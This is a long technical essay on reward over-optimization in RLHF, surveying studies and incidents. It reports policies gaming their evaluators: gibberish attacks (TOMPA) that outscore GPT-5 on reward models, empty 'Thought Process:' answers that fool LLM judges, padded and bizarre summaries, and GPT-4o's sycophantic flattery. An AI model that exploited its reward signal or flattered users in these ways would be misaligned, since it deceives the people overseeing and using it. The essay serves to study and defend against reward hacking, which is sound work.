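People confirmed 83% of the attacks against the 70-billion-parameter target, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool a judge model too. A shared blind spot is a plausible explanation, since the target is also built on Llama and base models leave traces in the reward models built on them, but nobody tested this. If the explanation is right, a judge model is a poor check on a reward model from the same family.

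Each target had its own flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron gave high scores to responses without punctuation. Attacks developed against the Skywork model had a weak effect on other models, and attacks developed against one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Size gave limited protection, since about four in five attacks on the largest target succeeded.

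### Retraining on the attacks

The attacks also produce training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response of above-average score and labeled the ordinary one as preferred, which required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the new pairs and trained again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

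Policies trained against the repaired reward models also kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In the synthetic test, their best gold reward was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse when training went on too long. The repair didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons, with a RewardBench score of 83.99 against 83.29 for conventional training.

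The procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, three times the 224 hours of ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to these pairs because they were too similar.

Two rounds made the reward model resistant to this attack. Adv-RM finds an error only when the second reward model disagrees with the target, so it misses any bad response that both models overrate. Another method, from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model's own scores to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges, then retrains the reward model on them.

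### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's policy starts as an ordinary language model, so its search starts among readable responses and mostly stays there. TOMPA, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, starts the search with unreadable text instead. A fixed mapping replaces each token the policy writes with another token, so the policy's fluent answers at the start of training reach the reward model as gibberish. Software decodes the replacement tokens into text, puts the text into the reward model's usual chat format and obtains a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the score. The attack uses no gradients from the reward model and no second model.

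The researchers tried two mappings. The first shuffles the vocabulary at random. For the second, they paired a policy with a reward model from a different family and looked up the policy's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for different pieces of text.

In both cases, the researchers replaced the near-identity T of ordinary RLHF with one that scrambles the response. Shuffling barely changes the reachable set, because nearly every string can still come from some output, but it makes gibberish likely and English very unlikely. Adv-RM's policy could have written the same gibberish, but it had almost no chance of sampling any.

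Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. Their main target was an eight-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, the leaderboard's successor. They also attacked a model of the same size built on Qwen. An attack succeeded if the response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

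| Response | Llama model: mean score | Llama model: success | Qwen model: mean score | Qwen model: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, token numbers reused | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, vocabulary shuffled | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

All 800 responses from the shuffled attack on the Llama model scored higher than GPT-5's. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference implies odds of about 500,000 to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

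The Qwen model was a little harder to attack. With the shuffled vocabulary, 743 of 800 responses beat GPT-5, and on six of the 100 prompts, none of the eight attempts did.

The mapping alone achieved very little. Before training, shuffled answers to the Llama model averaged −18.15, far below random tokens, and only nine of the 800 beat GPT-5. The mapping stayed fixed during training, so the entire 62-point rise came from changes in what the policy wrote.

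The high scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the token-number attack on the Llama model at 256-token intervals and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions had negative scores. At 1,792 tokens the average was only about +7, well below GPT-5's, and with the last 256 tokens it jumped above +30. The reward model was therefore not adding up points for each strange fragment. Training scored only finished responses, so the policy was never rewarded for making the shorter versions score well. A developer who tested only the first 1,000 tokens of such a response would have missed the problem.

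Unlike ordinary RLHF, the experiment uses the scrambling map and turns off the KL penalty, and both differences favor the attacker. It establishes that a top-ranked reward model greatly overrates some gibberish and that reinforcement learning can find that gibberish from scores alone. Finding it is much harder for a policy that starts from readable English and is penalized for departing from it. The targets were also conventional reward models, not ones that Bukharin and colleagues had hardened, and nobody has reported whether two rounds of Adv-RM would have helped. Adv-RM's examples are mostly readable, so there is little reason to assume that they would protect against gibberish. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on their own examples to future work.

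### Rare strings that a search can still find

Zhang and colleagues' baseline rules out one explanation of these results for the Llama model, that it gives arbitrary scores to anything unfamiliar. If it did, many random strings should score well, but none of 800 beat GPT-5's answer. For the Qwen model, eight did, most likely on prompts where GPT-5's answer had scored unusually low.

Overrated strings are a small share of all strings, but there can still be a huge number of them. If none of 800 random strings succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of all such strings would. But 0.4% of the 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ possible strings of 2,048 tokens is more than 10¹⁰⁴⁵⁷, so the baseline is compatible with any number of overrated strings from a few up to that figure.

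Rarity alone also doesn't make overrated strings hard to find. In the shuffled attack, the average score climbed from −18 to almost +44, passing GPT-5's +17. At each stage, some of the policy's samples scored better than others, and making those more likely led to still better ones. If each overrated string were surrounded by strings with ordinary low scores, the policy could find one only by luck.

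In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They used the models' gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954, on a scale where 1 means near-certain success. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same tokens also raised the average score of flawed solutions to the next year's problems, from 0.305 to 0.924.

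The researchers then made small changes to the added tokens and scored the results. Scores were low and scattered around random tokens but formed a wide peak around the optimized ones, so slightly different sequences still scored well. A policy that samples its text can produce one of these sequences much more easily than a single exact string. This measurement covers one small model and eight solutions, so it may not apply to larger reward models.

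The search largely failed on two larger models, each with seven billion parameters. The score of the one from the same series as the small model rose only from 0.287 to 0.352 at best, and the score of the other, built on Qwen, fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues think the search failed on the Qwen model because that model scores a solution by its worst step, and tokens that raise one step's score can lower another's. But a failed search is weak evidence that a reward model has no serious errors. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic test, an attack that replaced words with synonyms never met the strict criterion, whereas Adv-RM met it on every test prompt against the same reward model.

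## What exploits has ordinary training found?

Most developers who train a policy against a reward model are not trying to exploit its flaws, but training pushes the score up at every step and can produce a policy that does. OpenAI researchers saw this in one of the first large RLHF experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained several policies against the same early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

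A little optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, labelers' opinion of the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

One policy ended up 250 nats from its starting point. Given a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" followed by complaints about negative effects, swearing at the landlord and pleas for help. It wrote nearly the same thing about other posts, with someone "stubbornly" doing something despite a compromise offer, followed by three question marks. Most of the samples end in "pls" or "pls halp". A distance of 250 nats over fewer than 48 tokens is more than 5 nats per token, so training had made each token at least 180 times as likely as before, on a geometric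 average.

The summaries are terribly written, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that they still give the rough gist of each post. The problem also occurs without a neural network as evaluator. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward models.

### Where does quality peak?

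Gao and colleagues traced the whole rise and fall with their simulated gold reward. They optimized against proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, using two methods. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't train the policy, but it still moves the distribution of responses away from the starting policy's, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

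Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Two formulas fit the measurements well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization produces gains at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit data up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

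The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / 2β and R = α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of d log d is log d + 1, which gives:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = β exp(α/β − 1)

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 above its starting value when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples it is still up by 1.16, and it would return to its starting value only at 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples. If reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 above its starting value when d = e², or about 7.4, which is 55 nats. It returns to its starting value at about 400 nats.

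Best-of-n rarely does much damage in practice, because nobody will draw 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach a KL divergence of 400 nats, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. It also needs far more divergence to make the same progress, so divergence alone is not a good way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

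Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to distance from the training data. As the policy changes, its responses look less like those in the reward model's comparisons, and features that used to correlate with quality no longer do. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, since they presumably generalize better. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

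The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. If the freedom to write anything were dangerous mainly in more capable policies, we would expect the larger one to exploit the proxy faster. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas may fail for models that are.

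### What does a KL limit buy?

Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of several strengths on divergence from the starting model. They found that the gold reward depended only on how far a policy had diverged, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

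This makes sense, because the penalty for each nat of KL divergence is the same whether the policy changed to give better answers or to exploit a flaw in the reward model. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the result was sensitive to training settings, and PPO already limits how much the policy changes per update, so a penalty might help more in another set-up. Stopping early is still useful if one knows when to stop.

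Aouad and colleagues tried to work that out in September 2026, from the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is expected to lie at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best response it covers. A KL budget of K nats separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). Putting the two together:

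gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Setting p to 1 for simplicity, 3,000 comparisons give a ceiling of about 4.2σ, and 300,000 give about 5.2σ. A hundred times as many labels raise the ceiling by less than a quarter. The largest budget worth spending rises from 8.7 to 13.3 nats. Past that point, further divergence cannot raise the ceiling and only adds risk. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data.

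To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded each proxy's peak gold reward. For the smallest proxies, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the predicted form. With noiseless labels, √(log M) did fit better for the two larger proxies.

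The experiments cover best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and a reweighting of those same samples that approximates KL-penalized training. They used no reinforcement learning and no human labels. The law describes the height of the peak, not the decline after it, and methods that use as much KL divergence as PPO may reach the peak only at a much larger divergence. The law is a useful guide to how little extra optimization more data can support, but I would not use it to decide how far to optimize in a real training run.

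### Length and formatting

The best-documented exploit is writing longer responses. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a second group of people preferred the edited version (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

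The policies learned to write longer summaries, which people preferred to the human-written references. Correcting for length reduced this preference by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger policy, so length explained some of the apparent improvement but not most of it. It is hard to say how much of the five points was an exploit, because a longer summary can also contain more of the post.

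Gao and colleagues mention that optimized policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. They suggest two possible explanations. Longer answers may really have been better throughout the training data, and the reward model extends that pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. Or informative answers may tend to be long, in which case a policy can match their length by padding, without adding information.

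Formatting is similar to length, as Bukharin and colleagues' over-trained policies showed. A careful reader would mark a padded or over-formatted answer down a little but might still call it decent. Ordinary length bias is therefore usually too mild to count as an adversarial example, but the summaries about stubborn landlords clearly qualify.

### Confident wrong answers

Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected, using a tiny proxy with 12 million parameters, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of a hundred was a fluent sentence about tornadoes and the sharp debris in their winds, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model also scored it well, at 0.55, slightly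 higher than the sponge.

Anyone who knows the riddle can see that the tornado is wrong. With a harder question, a labeler may not notice the error, and then the reward model learns from comparisons that already favor the confident answer. Gao and colleagues call this a second source of over-optimization. Their experiment can't capture it because the gold model is correct by definition.

Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI project, human labelers gave good marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. A reward model trained on such labels may predict the labelers' judgments perfectly well and still favor poor summaries. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the problem by training the labelers, answering their questions in a chat room and checking their work throughout. The labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as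 researchers agreed with one another (73%).

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 the same weakness reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

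The update combined several changes that had each looked good in isolation, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

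Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each candidate model, said the new model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Whether a human would be fooled therefore depends on the human and on how much time they have. A user who clicks thumbs-up after a pleasant answer is reacting honestly. If the reward signal predicted such clicks correctly, the flattery was not an adversarial example for the reward model. The mistake was to treat the clicks as a measure of good advice, and collecting more of them would only have made the signal better at predicting clicks. The flattery also required no unusual text, since any chatbot trained on human writing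 can already flatter.

### Goblins

OpenAI's later models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT users could choose. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By the time of GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

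OpenAI compared responses to the same training problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the responses with those words higher. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, not creature metaphors in particular, but these were evidently an easy way to produce it.

Training applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI then found many examples containing these words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. This suggests a loop in which the reward favored the habit, the policy wrote more of it, and some of that text became training data for the next model. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by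 then and still picked up the habit.

A careful reader of any single response would find little to object to, and might even enjoy the goblin. The fault is the repetition, which appears only across thousands of responses. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect that the same joke appeared in the last hundred, and neither can a labeler who sees one comparison at a time. The goblin therefore illustrates how far training can amplify a small preference better than it illustrates a fooled evaluator.

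### Answers with nothing in them

The clearest case of ordinary training producing a true adversarial example involves a different kind of evaluator. On problems with known answers, some developers use a language model as a judge. It reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. This should be easier than predicting human taste, because the judge only has to compare two answers.

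Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judge. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. When the researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, and most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

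Nobody had set out to attack the judge, and the discovery prompted the study. The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, did not prevent the collapse. The judge's instructions told it to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, at least in the version that Zhao and colleagues used for their later tests. A careful human would not accept "Thought Process:" as the solution to a mathematics problem, especially with the correct answer on the same page.

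Many good solutions begin with those two words, and only the early stop is odd. Training moved the model away from sensible answers without making it produce gibberish.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. Some were openers like "Solution", in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table gives the share that each judge wrongly accepted, first averaged over all strings and benchmarks, then for the worst combination of the two:

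| Judge | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst when the answer was a blank space and the problem came from a set of high-school competition problems. The large Qwen model agreed more closely with human graders on ordinary responses than the small one did, but it was much easier to fool with empty answers.

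Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Hiding the question from the judge cut the large Qwen model's average error on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, which fits this idea. It cut the error on a set of open-ended reasoning questions only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't be complete. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the arithmetic error to 95.5%.

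The retrained judge in the last row was trained on 20,000 extra examples, each pairing the first sentence of a solution with the label "no". None of the ten test strings was among them. The repair barely reduced ordinary accuracy, but the researchers made it after they knew what the exploit looked like.

### How often does this happen?

Published cases are a poor guide to how often training finds exploits, because uneventful runs are seldom published. Zhao and colleagues also show a comparable run that did not collapse. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, describes attempts to get Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to learn exploits in programming tasks through reinforcement learning. Across different settings, mixes of exploits and numbers of attempts, the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.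 Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey of mostly coding agents, found mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit their evaluators more often, though the models' methods have become more sophisticated.

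## If every string is reachable, why does training rarely end in gibberish?

Ordinary training has produced padding, flattery and goblins, but published runs almost never end in unreadable strings like those TOMPA found. A text policy could write such strings, and at least one leading reward model would score them far above a good answer. But the policy learns only from responses it samples, and it starts from a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on sensible text. If a policy produces a kind of response with probability p, the first one takes 1/p samples on average, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. A response with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ will therefore effectively never appear by chance.

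The KL penalty is a second obstacle, since it lowers the policy's reward when the policy moves towards text it would rarely have written before. The two obstacles rule out very different amounts of text.

### What the penalized objective favors

The standard objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which policy maximizes it. For a single prompt, define a new distribution:

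π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)). If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, π₀ cancels out:

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy we are training, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the starting policy with every response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. At a β of 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before rescaling.

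Now let S be a set of exploits with total starting probability p₀. Suppose every exploit scores Δ points more than an ordinary response, and all ordinary responses score the same. Under π*, the odds of an exploit are:

π*(S) / π*(not S) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp(Δ/β)

The exploits take over, meaning they get more than half the probability, when these odds exceed 1. For small p₀ that happens when:

ln(1/p₀) < Δ/β

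The left side measures, in nats, how unlikely the exploits were at the start of training, and the right side is the threshold. The switch to exploits is sharp. When the left side is 10 nats below the threshold, the odds already favor the exploits by 22,000 to one.

TOMPA's best attack gained about 26 points over GPT-5's answers. With an illustrative β of 0.05, the threshold is 26/0.05 = 520 nats. The optimal policy would thus consist almost entirely of exploits even if the starting policy wrote one only once in 10²²⁵ attempts. A β of 0.05 isn't especially lax. It was the most conservative setting in the experiments of *Where to Look* (2026), a paper on models that search for a viewpoint in a 3D scene. The threshold depends just as much on the size of the reward:

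| β | Threshold for a gain of 1 | Threshold for a gain of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 260 nats |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 520 nats |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 2,600 nats |
| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 26,000 nats |

A random sequence of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a probability of about e^−24,000 under a uniform distribution, and a policy trained on English usually gives it less. The negative log-probability of any single string of that kind is therefore far above 520 nats. However, a policy is more likely to produce some string from a set of exploits than any particular one, and repetitive gibberish is more likely than random gibberish because a language model assigns a higher probability to a fragment that has just appeared several times. Zhang and colleagues don't report how likely an ordinary policy would be to write their strings, so it is unclear whether they fall above or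 below 520 nats.

The formula also helps explain why the exploits found by ordinary training look natural. Two responses with the same score keep their original relative probabilities under π*. If padding and gibberish each earned three undeserved points from the reward model, the optimal policy would favor padding, because the starting policy was far more likely to produce it. Dymetman works out the extreme case, in which a checker gives 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. As β shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches the starting policy's own valid answers in their original proportions. In an example with five possible answers, the three valid ones start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and end with 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate the policy on a few valid answers.

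### What sampling can find

Training may never reach the objective's optimum. With N independent samples from the starting policy, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is about 1 − exp(−N × p₀), where p₀ is the chance that a single sample is an exploit. A billion samples give a 63% chance of finding an exploit if p₀ is one in a billion, which is a negative log-probability of about 21 nats (ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7). Much rarer exploits will probably be missed. At 30 nats, the chance that a billion samples include even one exploit falls to about one in 10,000.

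With these numbers, the objective favors exploits within about 21 nats and they are easy to find, so we should expect training to find them. Excess length and agreeable answers presumably fall in this range, since any chatbot already produces them. Beyond 520 nats, the penalty outweighs the gain. Between about 21 and 520 nats, the objective favors exploits, but training won't find them by chance.

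Training can still reach these exploits through a chain of intermediates, if each one scores better than the last. Suppose an exploit lies 100 nats away. Finding it directly would take about 10⁴³ samples. If the route splits into ten steps of 10 nats each, and training makes each intermediate common before the next step, each step takes about 22,000 samples, or about 220,000 in total. Each step must also add at least as much reward as the KL penalty takes away, which is half a point at a β of 0.05.

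The OpenAI policy that wrote about stubborn landlords seems to have followed such a route. It ended up 250 nats from its starting point, so the starting policy would have written a typical summary from the final policy less than once in 10¹⁰⁸ attempts. The policy got there by gradually making its summaries stranger, and the reward model's scores rose along the way.

Training can reach an exploit through gradual steps more easily with a reward model than with a pass/fail test. If every response to a prompt fails a test, the scores are all equal and the algorithm learns nothing from them. A reward model gives almost any two responses slightly different scores, so training can start moving towards an exploit long before any sample reaches it. Whether it gets there depends on whether that particular reward model's scores rise along the way.

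### One lucky sample is rarely enough

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a policy must produce a rare behavior by chance before training picks it up. They built a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. A few chests have a changed lock that the key never opens, and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games and controlled how often those games showed a player switching tools at the right moment. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a reward for leaving the room.

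When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions in the original games, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 did. Training reduced the rare switch's probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and so kept being reinforced.

The algorithm, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The best predictor of whether a model learned the behavior was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. About 10 such groups gave a one-in-ten chance of learning it, 35 gave even odds and 80 gave nine in ten. If large models also needed about 35 successes, a billion samples would reach behaviors with log-probabilities down to about −17 nats, instead of −21. But the figure of 35 is specific to this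 game, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

Two other results from the experiment suggest that the limit is less strict than it appears. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the earlier runs had found. The models also learned a general habit. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of using the tool there rose by 93 percentage points. Training can therefore raise the probability of strings the policy has never sampled, if they result from a habit it has practiced elsewhere. For an exploit like flattery, the relevant starting probability is the policy's chance of flattering at all, which is far higher than its chance of writing any particular flattering sentence.

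Training can also make an exploit rarer, even when the starting policy could easily find it. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. They construct a problem in which the starting policy needs at most about six samples on average to find the highest-scoring response. Training nevertheless makes that response exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises, as other responses with decent scores gain probability at its expense. Reversing this decline then takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent the decline, because the penalty becomes strong only after the response's probability is tiny.

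Huang and colleagues treat this collapse as a defect, since they want training to find the best response. But if the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the collapse accidentally protects the developer. The proof uses one artificial problem, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in practice.

### How much KL divergence does an exploit use?

A developer can also set a limit on the KL divergence directly. To move a set S from probability p₀ to probability q, a policy needs at least:

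KL ≥ q ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))

The smallest change that does this multiplies every probability inside S by one factor and every probability outside S by another, and its size is exactly this amount. Any other change also rearranges probabilities within the two groups, which makes it larger. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable checkers, uses the same formula for a policy's total share of bad answers.

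KL divergence is an average over responses, so a policy can keep it low while producing something extremely unlikely, as long as it does so rarely. For exploits that start at 100 nats, the divergence is 100 nats if the policy uses them every time, 49 if it uses them half the time, and only 0.94 if it uses them in 1% of responses. A limit of 10 nats would still allow exploits at the 520-nat threshold in about 2% of responses. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

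A KL limit restricts frequent exploitation much more than occasional exploitation. Occasional exploitation usually adds little to the average reward, because the gain is proportional to how often the policy does it, but it can add a lot if the exploit's score is enormous.

### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study that exception. They write the proxy reward as the true quality of a response plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare under the starting policy. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

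exp(a × t) × P(error > t) → ∞ for every a > 0

In that case, they prove, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, with no gain in true quality. The construction moves a probability of c/t onto responses with errors above t. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c, because c/t times t is c. The cost in KL divergence is roughly:

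(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(error > t) )

Suppose c = 10 and the error has the heavy-tailed distribution P(error > t) = 1/t³. At t = one million, the policy uses the exploits once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. At t = one billion, the divergence is less than a millionth of a nat. As t grows, the gain stays above 10 while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no KL limit above zero prevents the gain. In the earlier formula, Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no optimum.

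With normally distributed errors, P(error > t) falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). Large errors are then so rare that moving probability onto them in the same way requires about 5t nats, or 500 nats at t = 100. Similar reasoning lies behind the σ√(2K) cap from Aouad and colleagues, but their cap applies to the gain in gold reward, and they assume that gold rewards, rather than errors, are normally distributed.

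Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example with t = one million, the starting policy produces such an error once in 10¹⁸ samples, so a billion samples have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including one. Heavy tails remove the penalty's protection, but the sampling limit remains.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with two open models, and 16,000 responses by Llama 2 7B Chat with the larger of the two. The scores of the chatbot's responses looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to interpret, but on balance the evidence pointed to light tails. However, 16,000 samples are too few to show how scores are distributed among responses rarer than about 1 in 16,000, or about 10 nats.

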